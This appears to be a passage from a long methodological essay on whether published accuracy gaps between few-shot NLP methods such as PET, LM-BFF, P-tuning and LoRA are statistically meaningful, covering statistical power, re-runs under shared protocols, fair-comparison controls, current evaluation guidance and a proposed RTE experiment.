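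For small paired samples, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends an interval by Bonett and Price, which adds one to each disagreement count before applying the usual formula. In tests on synthetic and real data, its 95% intervals contained the true difference at least 90% of the time in every condition. A competing method gave narrower intervals, but they contained the true difference only 80% of the time in the worst case.

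### Statistical power

A comparison can also fail to detect a real improvement. Statistical power is the probability that a test gives a significant result when one method really is better, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. If two methods disagree on a share *d* of the items, the smallest true lead that a paired test detects with 80% power is roughly

δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(*d*/*n*).

If two methods disagree on 20% of the items, the true gap between their accuracies must be about 16.7 points on CB's development set, 7.5 on RTE's and 1.3 on MNLI's matched set for a paired test at the 5% level to detect it 80% of the time. Most of the gaps between prompt-based methods on CB and RTE are smaller than these.

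Low power also exaggerates the improvements that researchers find. Suppose a new method is truly three points better on RTE and disagrees with the old one on 20% of the items. The test then gives a significant result only about one time in five. When it does, the measured lead is at least 5.3 points, because a smaller lead would not be significant. If researchers publish only significant results, readers will see an improvement nearly twice its true size or larger.

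Card and colleagues collected accuracy comparisons from 14 papers on GLUE and found that most did not report a significance test on the test set. They estimated that only 46% of the claimed improvements came from comparisons with adequate statistical power, and that about 51% would have been statistically significant.

For the best models of 2020, the smallest detectable improvement was estimated at 1.23 points on RTE's test set and 0.67 on MNLI's matched test set. These figures are much lower than those for the development sets, partly because RTE's test set has 3,000 items and partly because strong models agree on most answers. They don't apply to few-shot results measured on 277 development items.

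### Guidance on error bars

Miller suggests reporting the number of questions and the standard error beside each accuracy. When two models are compared, Miller also suggests reporting the paired difference, its confidence interval and the correlation between the models' scores. According to ExecutiveGov, a NIST draft from early 2026 recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors for benchmark scores.

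Averaging repeated answers makes paired comparisons more sensitive. Wang calculates that on HumanEval's 164 tasks, two models scoring near 50% must differ by 11 points for the difference to be distinguishable from chance in an unpaired comparison of single runs. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Error bars on single scores don't show how reliable a ranking is. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, ranked eight models by how consistently they extracted the same structure from a prompt, then repeatedly redrew the prompts at random and reranked the models. The last-placed model kept its position in 99% of the redraws, but the top two each kept theirs in only 68%. Sarkar concludes that the ranking reliably identifies the worst model but not the best.

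### One published gap, worked through

The 4.8-point gap between LM-BFF's RTE scores with a manual and a searched template makes a good test case, because little else differs between the two. If the two sets of five runs, with standard deviations of 3.6 and 2.2 points, were independent, the standard error of the gap would be

√(3.6²/5 + 2.2²/5) = 1.9 points.

The 95% interval, adjusted for the small number of runs, is about 0.3 to 9.3 points, with a *p*-value near 0.04. The searched template therefore seems to do better on these 277 items, though the interval only narrowly excludes zero. If Gao and colleagues used the same five draws for both templates, a paired comparison would be more precise, but it would require the score for each draw.

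A claim about RTE-like questions in general must also allow for the choice of items. Wang's rule of thumb gives a standard error of about 2.75 points for the difference between two single runs. Averaging over five models should reduce this, but the size of the reduction can't be worked out from the published figures. The combined standard error is 3.3 points if the 2.75 is unchanged and 2.3 points if it halves. The gap is therefore 1.4 to 2.1 standard errors, so it may or may not reach the 1.96 needed for significance.

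RTE also has the largest gap between the two templates among the 15 tasks in Gao and colleagues' main table. Picking out the largest of 15 gaps exaggerates the difference between the templates, just as reporting the best run exaggerates a method's accuracy. If the two templates were equally good on every task, 15 independent tests would produce at least one *p*-value below 0.05 more than half the time. The searched template had a higher mean on nine tasks, a lower mean on four and the same mean on two. It may well be slightly better overall, but the RTE result alone doesn't establish a 4.8-point improvement.

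## What changed when published methods were re-run under one protocol

The comparison of LM-BFF's two templates showed that it is hard to tell from published figures how much of a gap between two scores is real. Re-running the competing methods with the same data, selection procedure and backbone is a more direct check. Four teams did this between 2021 and 2023, and each team's results contradicted part of what earlier papers had reported.

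### Six methods on ALBERT, published and re-run

Zheng and colleagues re-ran six prompt-based methods on ALBERT and compared the results with earlier scores. They trained each method on 32 examples and chose its settings with Multi-Splits, their procedure for repeatedly splitting 64 labelled examples into two halves. The comparison covers RTE, COPA and WiC, a SuperGLUE task in which a system judges whether a word has the same sense in two sentences.

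| Method | RTE, earlier | RTE, re-run | COPA, earlier | COPA, re-run | WiC, earlier | WiC, re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PET | 69.8 | 72.8 | 95.0 | 81.8 | 52.4 | 53.9 |
| ADAPET | 76.5 | 74.3 | 89.0 | 81.8 | 54.4 | 58.1 |
| P-tuning | 76.5 | 63.3 | 87.0 | 85.3 | 56.3 | 55.5 |
| FlipDA | 70.7 | 70.9 | 89.2 | 87.5 | 54.1 | 57.2 |
| iPET | 74.0 | 72.4 | 95.0 | 84.0 | 52.2 | 54.8 |
| PET with hidden-word training | 62.2 | 71.5 | 86.7 | 85.8 | 51.3 | 52.4 |

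All six COPA scores fell when the methods were re-run, by 1 to 13 points, which supports Zheng and colleagues' conclusion that earlier papers generally overestimated accuracy on that task. They conclude the same about RTE, but there three scores fell and three rose. The average RTE score fell only because P-tuning dropped 13.2 points, while the other five methods gained 1.7 points on average. On WiC, five of the six scores rose.

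The rankings changed more than the average scores. PET and iPET had tied for first on COPA, but in the re-run iPET came fourth and PET tied with ADAPET for last. On RTE, ADAPET and P-tuning had the same published score, but in the re-run ADAPET came first and P-tuning came last.

ADAPET and P-tuning also swapped places on two tasks. ADAPET went from two points ahead on COPA to 3.5 behind, and from 1.9 points behind on WiC to 2.6 ahead. Neither set of scores shows which method is better on these tasks. The earlier COPA lead was two questions out of 100, and the re-run gaps are only about 1.4 and 1.6 standard errors, based on the spread over four runs. The 11-point gap on RTE is more than four standard errors, so chance in training probably doesn't explain it.

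### Which items Zheng and colleagues scored

If the re-run used different test items, that alone could have changed the scores. Zheng and colleagues released both the original SuperGLUE development set and a separate test set with their code, but the dataset's description doesn't identify which one they scored.

The scores appear to come from the development set. Each is an average over four trained models, so on CB's 56 development items it should be a whole number of correct answers out of 224. PET's 84.38% is 189 out of 224. The official test set has 250 items, so a score on it would be a whole number out of 1,000, and none of those rounds to 84.38%. Nearly all the other CB accuracies also fit the development set. On RTE, which has 277 development items, PET's 72.83% is 807 out of 1,108.

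Schick and Schütze's published PET scores in the table also come from the development set, so none of PET's shifts come from using different evaluation items. A switch to the official test sets would not have explained most of the shifts anyway. PET scored 90.8% on COPA, 67.2% on RTE and 50.7% on WiC on those sets. The switch would account for 4.2 of the 13.3 points that PET lost on COPA, and it would have lowered the RTE and WiC scores, which rose in the re-run.

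### What else differed in the re-run

Part of PET's drop on COPA comes from the re-run using a simpler system under the same name. Schick and Schütze's PET combined several templates and trained a final classifier on unlabelled data. Without that classifier, it scored 90.0% on COPA instead of 95.0%. Zheng and colleagues ran PET with one template and no unlabelled data, and averaged the scores of four models instead of combining their predictions. The remaining 8.3 points of the drop could come from the loss of the ensemble, the new training examples or the new settings.

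In the first version of their paper, Zheng and colleagues compared each method with PET. On COPA, ADAPET had trailed PET by 6.0 points and P-tuning had trailed it by 8.0 in the earlier scores. In the re-run, ADAPET tied with PET and P-tuning led it by 3.5. Zheng and colleagues attribute the change to an overestimate of PET in earlier work. But most of PET's earlier lead came from unlabelled data that the other two methods did not use. Without that data, PET scored 90.0%, which reduces the earlier gaps to 1.0 and 3.0 points.

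iPET's earlier COPA score was never an iPET result. COPA has too few unlabelled examples for iPET's repeated rounds of training, so Schick and Schütze copied PET's 95.0% into the iPET row. The apparent 11-point drop therefore compares two different methods.

P-tuning's original experiment was much closer to the re-run. *GPT Understands, Too* (2021), which introduced P-tuning, also used 32 training examples and no more than 32 development examples. But it trained for 3,500 steps, while Schick and Schütze used 250 for PET, because the learned prompt vectors needed more training. Zheng and colleagues allowed P-tuning either 250 or 500 steps. The original RTE score is 3.6 standard deviations above the re-run average, so a lucky run probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Too little training in the re-run is a plausible explanation.

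The step limit is probably not the only cause, because P-tuning reached 82.2% on RTE with DeBERTa under the same limit. Unfamiliarity with the method is also an unlikely cause, since Zheng and four of the other researchers on the re-run had co-written the P-tuning paper.

Between the two versions of the paper, ALBERT's re-run scores on the pronoun task WSC changed, while most results on other tasks stayed the same. PET rose from 75.7% to 80.1% and ADAPET from 78.1% to 78.9%, which put PET ahead. The notes published with the code describe a possible reason. Zheng and colleagues ran the same WSC experiment on two types of graphics card, with identical code, settings and software, and the results "vary a lot". Software versions also affected few-shot accuracy.

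### Full fine-tuning and lighter methods

Chen and colleagues tested a different claim, that training a small fraction of a model's parameters works as well as full fine-tuning. They ran full fine-tuning, adapters, prefix tuning, LoRA and BitFit on 12 GLUE and SuperGLUE datasets, using RoBERTa-base. They used separate items for early stopping and scoring, which many earlier papers had not done. Each score is an average of 20 runs, or 10 on the four largest datasets. The metric is accuracy for most tasks, F1 for CB and MRPC, and a correlation for the sentence-similarity task STS-B.

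| Datasets | Full fine-tuning | Adapters | Prefix tuning | LoRA | BitFit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three with under 1,000 training examples | 62.7 | 69.0 | 53.5 | 70.6 | 67.1 |
| Five with 1,000 to 10,000 | 79.8 | 79.4 | 74.8 | 77.9 | 79.0 |
| Four with over 10,000 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 90.4 | 90.6 | 90.1 |
| All 12 | 79.4 | 80.6 | 74.7 | 80.3 | 79.7 |

Adapters, LoRA and BitFit all score higher than full fine-tuning on the overall average, but only because of the three smallest datasets (CB, COPA and WSC). On the four largest, full fine-tuning scores higher than every lighter method.

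WSC doesn't help compare the methods. Full fine-tuning, adapters, LoRA and BitFit all scored exactly 63.46% on it with a standard deviation of zero, presumably because each model gave the same answer to every item. The lead on small datasets is therefore based on CB's 56 scored items and COPA's 100.

Small datasets can also be easier or harder than large ones, so Chen and colleagues varied the amount of training data within the same tasks. The MNLI results below are accuracies on the matched section.

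| MNLI training examples | Full fine-tuning | Adapters | Prefix tuning | LoRA | BitFit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 58.6 | 60.9 | 36.4 | 63.1 | 61.5 |
| 5,000 | 78.2 | 78.0 | 77.8 | 77.7 | 78.9 |
| 50,000 | 84.7 | 84.0 | 83.0 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| About 353,000 | 87.4 | 86.9 | 86.3 | 87.0 | 85.5 |

LoRA scores 4.5 points higher than full fine-tuning with 500 examples but 1.5 points lower with 50,000. Across seven tasks with 500 examples, adapters, LoRA and BitFit beat full fine-tuning by an average of only 0.8 to 1.6 points, much less than on the three smallest datasets. Chen and colleagues attribute this advantage to overfitting. Full fine-tuning fits a tiny training set very quickly, and its loss on new items then starts to rise.

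Prefix tuning trailed full fine-tuning in all three size groups, although earlier papers had reported that the two matched. It did worst of the five methods on the small and medium datasets. The earlier papers reported a single run. When Chen and colleagues compared only the best run of each method, prefix tuning came close to full fine-tuning on most of the 12 datasets. The earlier scores are therefore achievable, but a user who trains the model once should expect a much lower score.

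Their SST-2 results look doubtful because full fine-tuning, prefix tuning and LoRA all scored exactly 94.15% with no variation over ten runs, whereas Dodge and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.28 points with BERT on the same dataset. Leaving SST-2 out doesn't change the conclusion, because full fine-tuning still leads on the other three large datasets by 0.6 to 1.6 points on average.

### Hand-written prompts and no prompt at all

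Researchers have put a lot of work into writing and searching for templates. In *Cutting Down on Prompts and Parameters*, Logan, Balažević and colleagues (2022) asked how much that work matters when the model is also trained on the examples. They compared hand-written templates from earlier papers with "null prompts", which contain only the input texts and a gap. For RTE, a null prompt is the premise, the gap and the hypothesis, and the verbalizer words are still "Yes" and "No".

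The researchers re-ran the methods on eight tasks with two backbones and ten random seeds. They drew 32 examples per class and chose settings by cross-validation on all of them. They then trained on 16 per class and used the other 16 to decide when to stop. The table averages the scores over the eight tasks, five measured by accuracy (matched accuracy for MNLI) and three by F1.

| Method | RoBERTa-large | ALBERT-xxlarge |
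|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | 54.0 | 37.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.3 | 58.1 |
| Hand-written prompt, all weights trained | 72.1 | 74.2 |
| Null prompt, all weights trained | 69.9 | 70.0 |
| Hand-written prompt, BitFit | 72.6 | 74.2 |
| Null prompt, BitFit | 72.5 | 65.4 |

On RoBERTa, removing the template lowers the score by 2.2 points when all weights are trained and by almost nothing with BitFit. Logan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning greatly reduces the need to engineer prompts, and they recommend null prompts with BitFit. The ALBERT results don't support that recommendation, because the null prompt lowers BitFit's average by almost nine points on that model.

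Averages also hide large losses on single tasks. With all of RoBERTa's weights trained, the null prompt scored 54.6% on RTE, against 68.8% for the hand-written prompt and 54.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. On QNLI, where a system judges whether a sentence answers a question, the null prompt was 8.4 points better. RTE is one of the tasks on which wording still matters a great deal after fine-tuning, which helps explain why Zheng and colleagues found that the template mattered more there than any other setting.

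Logan and colleagues also wrote one prompt per task by intuition, without testing alternatives. These prompts did noticeably worse than those from earlier papers and often worse than null prompts. A new user with only a few examples would probably write prompts more like these than like the published ones.

Some published scores changed little. For RTE, Logan and colleagues used a hand-written template almost the same as the one Gao and colleagues used in LM-BFF, with the same backbone and number of training examples. Logan and colleagues got 68.8%, and Gao and colleagues got 69.1%. On SST-2, the two teams got 92.6% and 92.7%.

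Searching for a prompt while keeping the model frozen worked poorly. Logan and colleagues tried AutoPrompt, which uses the model's gradients to search for prompt words, and two versions of prompt tuning. On average, none matched hand-written prompts, and on CB some scored about 40 F1 points below fine-tuning. Earlier papers had found prompt tuning competitive, but with larger models, other kinds of task or more trained parameters. Logan and colleagues consider those results consistent with their own, because prompt tuning falls behind in accuracy as models get smaller.

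### Automated and manual prompts

*Revisiting Automated Prompting* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared automated and manual prompts when the model is also fine-tuned. It tested AutoPrompt, LM-BFF with a manual template, and DART, which starts from a manual prompt and turns its template and verbalizer into trainable vectors. The baseline was ordinary fine-tuning. All four methods used RoBERTa-large, with 8, 16, 100 or 1,000 training examples per class, on six test sets.

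Manual prompts had the highest average in 13 of the 24 combinations, though these wins were spread very unevenly across tasks. Zhou and colleagues conclude that automated prompting does not consistently beat simple manual prompting, and that researchers should include manual prompts as a baseline.

| Test sets | Manual | DART | AutoPrompt | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI, MNLI matched and MNLI mismatched | 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
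| SST-2, spam detection and hate-speech detection | 2 | 7 | 0 | 3 |

Outside the inference tasks, DART wins more often than manual prompts do. On SST-2 with eight examples per class, DART scored 88.0% and manual prompts scored 77.6%, a gap of nearly five standard errors over five runs. The inference tasks count MNLI twice, and treating its two sections as separate evidence makes manual prompts look more dominant than they would with six unrelated tasks.

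Manual prompts had an advantage in selection as well. Zhou and colleagues compared four to six manual prompts for each dataset using 16 examples per class, then used the best one at every training size. The manual scores with eight examples per class therefore depend on a choice made with more data. AutoPrompt had to find ten prompt words and a verbalizer from the few examples available at each size. Zhou and colleagues suggest that fewer prompt words might have helped it. Its developers designed it for frozen models and larger training sets.

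The manual baseline scored lower in the re-run than in the original paper. With 16 examples per class, it reached 86.9% on SST-2 and 60.2% on MNLI's matched section, while Gao and colleagues had reported 92.7% and 68.3% for LM-BFF with a manual template. The search for settings differed, and the prompts may have too. An automated method that beat 86.9% on SST-2 in the re-run could still score below the published 92.7%.

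### Can a shared protocol be unfair?

Researchers whose method scores lower in a re-run can reply that the protocol didn't suit it. A search over settings finds a method's best accuracy only if it includes the right values, and two methods may need quite different ones.

Zheng and colleagues recommend searching the same set of settings for every method, but they made an exception for ordinary fine-tuning, which got 2,500 or 5,000 training steps, ten times as many as PET, ADAPET and P-tuning. They made no such exception for P-tuning, although its original paper had recommended longer training. In their search on DeBERTa, the 500-step maximum worked best for P-tuning on five of seven tasks, which suggests that longer training might have helped. The maximum was also best for ADAPET on five tasks, but for PET on only two.

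The methods also differed in how many templates were tried. On RTE, the search for PET and ADAPET covered six templates, while the search for P-tuning varied the network that produces its prompt vectors but not the template. iPET reused the best settings found for PET because searching again in each generation would have taken too long. Zheng and colleagues say a fuller search might have improved iPET's results.

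The same objection applies less strongly to Chen and colleagues' experiments, because they tried eight learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.01 for every method and also searched over the size of the parts added by adapters, prefix tuning and LoRA. But they used a small model, RoBERTa-base, and stopped training after ten epochs without improvement. Prefix tuning learns slowly at first, so this rule may have stopped some of its runs too early. Its poor scores are good evidence of how it performs on RoBERTa-base under these conditions, but only weak evidence of how it performs on larger models.

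The advantage of prompt-based methods over ordinary fine-tuning with a few dozen examples is much harder to attribute to the protocol. In Zheng and colleagues' re-run, every prompt-based method beat ordinary fine-tuning on every task with both backbones, even though ordinary fine-tuning had far more training steps. Logan and colleagues found that hand-written prompts led by an average of 11 points on RoBERTa and 16 on ALBERT. With 16 examples per class, Zhou and colleagues' manual prompts beat ordinary fine-tuning on all six test sets, by 5 to 27 points. These teams chose settings in different ways, so a single badly chosen grid of settings can't explain all three results.

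There are exceptions, and more data removes most of the lead. On the paraphrase task MRPC, ordinary fine-tuning beat hand-written prompts on both pretrained models that Logan and colleagues used when all weights were trained, as it had for Gao and colleagues. With 1,000 examples per class, Zhou and colleagues' hand-written prompts led by only 0.5 points on MNLI's matched section and trailed by 0.4 on SST-2.

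Chen and colleagues found that full fine-tuning overtakes lighter methods as the training set grows. This finding is also fairly secure for RoBERTa-base, since it appears both across datasets and when only training set size changes.

The ranking of the prompt-based methods is much less certain. Zheng and colleagues found no method that led on most tasks, and a wider search could change which one leads on each. They also tried up to 50 combinations of prompting method, self-training and hidden-word training per task, and reported the best for each. The best combination differed from task to task, and the average score of these winners was 2.9 points below that of RoBERTa trained on the full training sets. If the researchers picked the winners by their scores on the evaluation items, the true gap is probably larger.

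## What a fair comparison has to control

The controls needed for a fair comparison depend on its purpose. A researcher with a new training method may want to know whether it beats an older one when everything else is equal. Someone with 64 labelled examples and one graphics card wants to know which complete system will work best, whatever its components.

### Comparing methods and comparing systems

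Both aims can be written with the seven inputs to a score (test items *T*, labelled examples *L*, selection *S*, prompt *P*, backbone *B*, decoding *D* and seed *r*). To compare method *m* with method *n*, researchers need to measure

gap = average over *L* and *r* of [*f*ₘ(*T*, *L*, *S*, *P*ₘ, *B*, *D*, *r*) − *f*ₙ(*T*, *L*, *S*, *P*ₙ, *B*, *D*, *r*)].

Apart from the methods themselves, only the prompts differ between the two sides, because a wording that suits one method can cripple another.

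To compare complete systems, they need to measure

gap = average over *L* and *r* of [*f*ₘ(*T*, *L*, *S*ₘ, *P*ₘ, *B*ₘ, *D*ₘ, *r*) − *f*ₙ(*T*, *L*, *S*ₙ, *P*ₙ, *B*ₙ, *D*ₙ, *r*)],

where neither system may cost more than a limit *C*. The two systems share only the test items and the labelled examples. The cost limit, which can be in money, computing time or memory, takes over from the other controls.

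Schick and Schütze compared PET on ALBERT with GPT-3 to show how far a much smaller model could get, and for that purpose it is a reasonable comparison of systems. It is a poor comparison of fine-tuning with in-context learning because the backbones differ.

Government testers make a similar distinction. In *Best Practice* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives advice from the AI institutes of nine countries and the European Union. It recommends that evaluators always score outputs in the same way, but decide whether to hold prompts and settings constant based on their goal, because a prompt that suits a model badly shows little about what the model can do.

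### What to fix, what to tune and what to disclose

| Component | Comparing methods | Comparing systems | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test items and metric | same | same | dataset version, split, number of items, result on each item |
| Labelled examples | same draws, same total | same total | every label used to train, to choose settings or to write prompts |
| Unlabelled data | same for both, or none | allowed if a user would have it | source and amount |
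| Selection and search | same procedure, same number of training runs | anything within the cost limit | all settings tried, including rejected ones |
| Prompt | same number of candidates | each system's own | exact text, and the items used to choose it |
| Backbone | same, preferably on two models | free | exact version, earlier training on related tasks, date of use |
| Decoding and parsing | same | free decoding, same rule for judging answers | scoring rule, temperature, length limit, treatment of unusable answers |
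| Seeds | same number of runs | same number of runs | number of runs, mean, standard deviation |

Researchers can equalize the amount of labelled data in two ways. Zheng and colleagues count every label from the target task, including any used to choose a method's settings. Bragg and colleagues allow no validation or unlabelled data from the target task, so researchers must choose settings on other tasks. Both rules treat competing methods equally, but scores under one aren't comparable with scores under the other.

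Even with the same number of labels, two methods can use them differently. Bragg and colleagues compared LM-BFF with UniFew, their own prompt-based model, which turns every task into a multiple-choice question. Both had 16 training and 16 validation examples per class. LM-BFF used the validation examples to search over settings, while UniFew used them only to decide when to stop training. On SNLI, LM-BFF reached 77.5% and UniFew 75.6%. This is a fair comparison of the two complete methods at a fixed number of labels, but it doesn't show how UniFew would do with a full search.

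Giving each method the same search budget, measured in training runs, is a better control than giving each the same grid of settings. A shared grid favours whichever method it happens to suit, as the limit on training steps may have done in the re-run of P-tuning. Zheng and colleagues themselves list defining the search space in advance as an open challenge. With the number of runs fixed, the people running the comparison can let each method's developers propose the settings to try before anyone sees a test score.

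The International Network recommends three separate sets of items for developing and testing prompts. Evaluators try things out on two to five items, tune prompts and settings on 70–80% of the rest, and report a score on the remaining 20–30%. The network calls these percentages a rule of thumb, since the absolute sizes matter more. Splitting RTE's 277-item development set this way would leave only 55 to 83 items for the final score, with a 95% interval of ten to twelve points on each side. Researchers can instead tune on RTE's 2,490 training examples and keep the whole development set for scoring.

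A fair comparison gives training on related tasks to both methods or neither, even if they share a backbone. In tests by Bragg and colleagues, this training raised UniFew's average accuracy from 56.5% to 71.0% when the model saw no examples of the new task, and from 69.3% to 77.9% when it saw a few. Both gains are larger than most gaps between few-shot methods.

Researchers also make choices after the runs are over. Sarkar measured some models more than once and needed a rule for combining the results. Two defensible rules gave different scores for four of the eight models, and the choice between them changed the study's headline figure by seven percentage points.

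### When two methods cannot share a model

PET and LM-BFF were designed for masked models. To run them on a left-to-right model, researchers would have to move the gap to the end of the prompt, which lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on SNLI by 11.4 points. They could instead let each method use a backbone that suits it and match the two models in size and training text, but the result would then compare whole systems, not methods alone. A careful paper would report every combination that works and leave the others blank.

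Prompt length also limits comparisons, because 32 examples don't fit in an ALBERT prompt, so in-context learning can't use as many as PET. Using fewer examples puts in-context learning at a disadvantage, since it usually benefits from longer prompts. Bragg and colleagues designed their benchmark around this limit, with at most five examples for each of at most ten classes, so a prompt never has to hold more than 50.

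If a company sells access to a model but not its weights, researchers may be unable to fine-tune it, so they can compare it only as a system. They can still put the same labelled examples in its prompt and test it on the same items. They should report the price per item, the exact model name and the date of the test. Four of the eight hosted models in Sarkar's study disappeared within ten weeks, so nobody can repeat the study as he ran it. Saved answers to each item would let later researchers run a paired test against a model that no longer exists. Including an open-weight model in the same table also helps, since others can rerun it and check that their setup gives the same score.

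### FLEX and the number of episodes

Bragg and colleagues designed FLEX, a few-shot benchmark, to test four kinds of transfer separately: to new classes, to new kinds of text, to new tasks, and directly from pre-training. FLEX varies the number of examples and doesn't balance the classes, because real users rarely have exactly 16 examples of each class. It also includes tests with no examples.

Each FLEX test consists of many episodes. An episode is a small learning problem with its own training examples and its own test items. With a fixed computing budget, researchers can run many episodes with few test items or few episodes with many. For tests with examples, the cost is

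*C* = *E* × (*c*ₜ + *N* × *c*ᵢ),

where *E* is the number of episodes, *N* the average number of test items in each, *c*ₜ the cost of training once and *c*ᵢ the cost of scoring one item. Training UniFew took about 95 seconds on a graphics card and scoring an item took roughly a tenth of a second, so one more episode cost about as much as 1,000 more test items.

Bragg and colleagues chose the number of episodes (*E*) and of test items per episode (*N*) with a procedure they call Sample Size Design. They simulated the benchmark 1,000 times for each combination, at true accuracies from 30% to 95%, and checked how often the 95% confidence interval contained the true accuracy. With 60 or fewer episodes, the intervals missed it too often at every compute budget. Raising the budget from 36 to 48 hours on one graphics card narrowed the intervals by 13%, but the next increase narrowed them by only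 9%. They settled on 48 hours, with 90 episodes of about 470 test items.

A formula from survey sampling gives a similar answer. The variance of the average score is

variance = (σ² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*) / *E*,

where σ is the standard deviation of accuracy between episodes and *p* the accuracy. For a fixed cost, the variance is smallest when

*N* = √(*c*ₜ/*c*ᵢ × *p*(1 − *p*)/σ²).

If training on one episode takes 1,000 times as much compute as testing one item, accuracy is 70%, and the standard deviation between episodes is three points, the best number of test items per episode is about 480. If the standard deviation is five points, the best number drops to about 290, and the compute saved can go to more episodes. Methods that take little compute to train should also use more episodes with fewer items each.

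LM-BFF's scores come from five draws, far fewer than 60. But FLEX can't be used to settle the RTE comparison, because RTE is one of its training tasks, not a test task. Papers that use FLEX's shared episodes can still use different backbones, so Bragg and colleagues ask researchers to report model size, pre-training data and the amount of computation with their results.

### Hidden test items and shared software

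Hidden test labels keep researchers from tuning directly on the scored items, but researchers who submit many times can still tune to the returned scores. GLUE and SuperGLUE publish their test questions and withhold only the answers, so a determined team could also label the questions itself. Hidden labels also don't equalize labelled examples, search budgets or backbone models.

Some testers now hide the test questions too. According to Defense One (2026), the US standards agency NIST has started a voluntary programme, AITE, that gives developers unseen test data with common metrics and scoring. It begins with image tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it doesn't yet help compare text classifiers.

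*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends keeping a large part of each test set private, because developers can train on released questions or use them to generate similar ones. The private part also works as a check, since a model that does much better on the public questions has probably trained on them or on close copies. There is still debate about how much to withhold. One drawback is that outsiders can't check the private questions for wrong labels.

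Shared programs such as Inspect and Moonshot send questions, handle errors and save answers in the same way for every model, so researchers make fewer mistakes in their own code. But researchers can still run the same program with different prompts, temperatures and length limits.

The model behind the program can also vary. The International Network warns that companies may host the same model with different context lengths or weights stored at lower precision, and that a wrongly formatted prompt can lower scores without any visible error. It suggests a small trial run to check that results roughly match published ones. This check works only if the published score came from a similar setup, and many published scores come with too little detail to tell.

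### What current guidance asks for

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft in January 2026 that covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. The International Network's document builds on that draft and asks evaluators to record the model version, the company hosting the model, the exact code version, the prompt templates, and the settings for generating and scoring answers. It also asks them to keep every input and output, and a record of the settings they tried and rejected.

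In its post, ISED also asks for the test's purpose, its limitations, any conflict of interest, and a confidence interval on almost every score.

NIST recommends that researchers state whether they are estimating benchmark or generalized accuracy, and which statistical model they used. It favours mixed models, which estimate each system's ability and each question's difficulty together. The language models NIST tested averaged about 83% on two tasks in the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, word problems about small tables and a test of logical arguments. Their answers to the same question varied more from run to run on the logic task, while their scores varied more from question to question on the table task. Extra runs of each question should therefore help more on the logic task, and extra questions more on the table task.

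Sarkar asks for the measurement date, the raw outputs and how often each model keeps its rank when the prompts are redrawn.

Published results rarely follow this advice. *Evaluation Cards* checks whether about 102,000 published results include the settings needed to run them again. For ordinary benchmarks it requires only two, the temperature and the maximum output length. At least one required setting was missing in 96.5% of cases. For the 180 combinations of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, the developers' results included none of these settings and the outsiders' results included 16.6% of them.

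The database also has 181 cases in which several organizations reported the same model on the same metric. In 94 of them, the scores differed enough to trigger the 5% warning. The warning doesn't account for sampling noise, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

Most of this guidance is for people who test finished models. Researchers who compare training methods also need to control for which labelled examples are sampled, the training seeds and the search budget.

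### What the RTE table supports

The comparison opened with four RTE scores: 72.9% for GPT-3, 69.8% for PET, 69.1% for LM-BFF with a manual template, and 73.9% for LM-BFF with a searched template.

| Pair | Gap | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| LM-BFF, searched and manual | 4.8 | the searched template is probably better on these 277 items, by an uncertain amount |
| LM-BFF, searched, and PET | 4.1 | no conclusion about the methods, because the backbones differ |
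| GPT-3 and LM-BFF, manual | 3.8 | no ranking; the gap is about one standard deviation of LM-BFF's scores |
| GPT-3 and PET | 3.1 | no ranking; PET's score moved by five points between draws of examples |
| LM-BFF, searched, and GPT-3 | 1.0 | no ranking; the gap is three items |
| PET and LM-BFF, manual | 0.7 | no ranking; the gap is two items |

GPT-3 also scored 1.8 points higher than PET on the official test set. With 3,000 items, that gap is about two standard errors, counting only variation from the choice of test items, but a different draw of PET's training examples could put PET ahead.

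The table does support one claim about systems, which is that fine-tuned models with a few hundred million parameters came within a few points of a model with 175 billion. That finding doesn't depend on which system ranks first.

### An experiment that would settle it

The largest gap between methods from different papers is the 4.1 points between PET and LM-BFF with a searched template. A small experiment could show whether it comes from the method or the backbone:

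1. Draw 25 separate sets of 64 labelled examples from RTE's training set. Each method may divide its 64 between training and selection as it likes.
2. Run both methods on each set with both ALBERT-xxlarge and RoBERTa-large, which makes 100 combinations.
3. Allow 12 training runs per combination. PET needs that many to train three models for each of four templates, and LM-BFF can use them to compare templates and settings. If its search needs more, both methods get more.
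4. Leave out PET's unlabelled data, and generate LM-BFF's templates with the version of T5 that trained only on plain text.
5. Score each final system on the 2,703 public RTE items outside its own 64, and publish the result on every item.

This takes 1,200 training runs and 1,600 labelled examples, with 64 used for each score. At PET's 45 minutes per run, the training would take about 900 hours on one graphics card, or under four days on ten. The training examples can also be used for scoring here because no system is tested on an example it learned from.

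If each method's accuracy has a standard deviation of 3.6 points between draws, the gap between two methods has a standard deviation of about 5.1 points. Averaging over 25 draws reduces that uncertainty to about 1.0 points, and the choice of test items contributes about 0.9 points. With both sources of uncertainty, the experiment can detect a true gap of about 3.8 points with 80% power. Twenty-five draws are fewer than FLEX would use, so the interval needs the larger multiplier for small samples.

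If LM-BFF leads clearly on both backbones, its method is better on RTE. If it leads on only one, the ranking depends on the backbone. If neither method leads, any difference is probably under four points. More draws would help only a little, because the choice of items would make gaps below about 2.5 points undetectable even with unlimited draws. Testing a single backbone would take half the runs, but the result might not carry over to the other.

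The comparison can't include GPT-3 because the original model is no longer accessible. Researchers could compare in-context learning with fine-tuning on an open left-to-right model whose context window can fit the examples, which would add 300 training runs. In-context learning would have to use the same 64 examples for every question, whereas GPT-3's developers drew new ones each time.

### Checklist for two scores from two papers

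1. Did both papers score the same items with the same metric? If not, the scores can't be ranked.
2. How many labels are behind each score, including those used to choose settings and prompts?
3. Are the backbones the same, down to the version and any earlier training on related tasks? If not, read the gap as one between systems.
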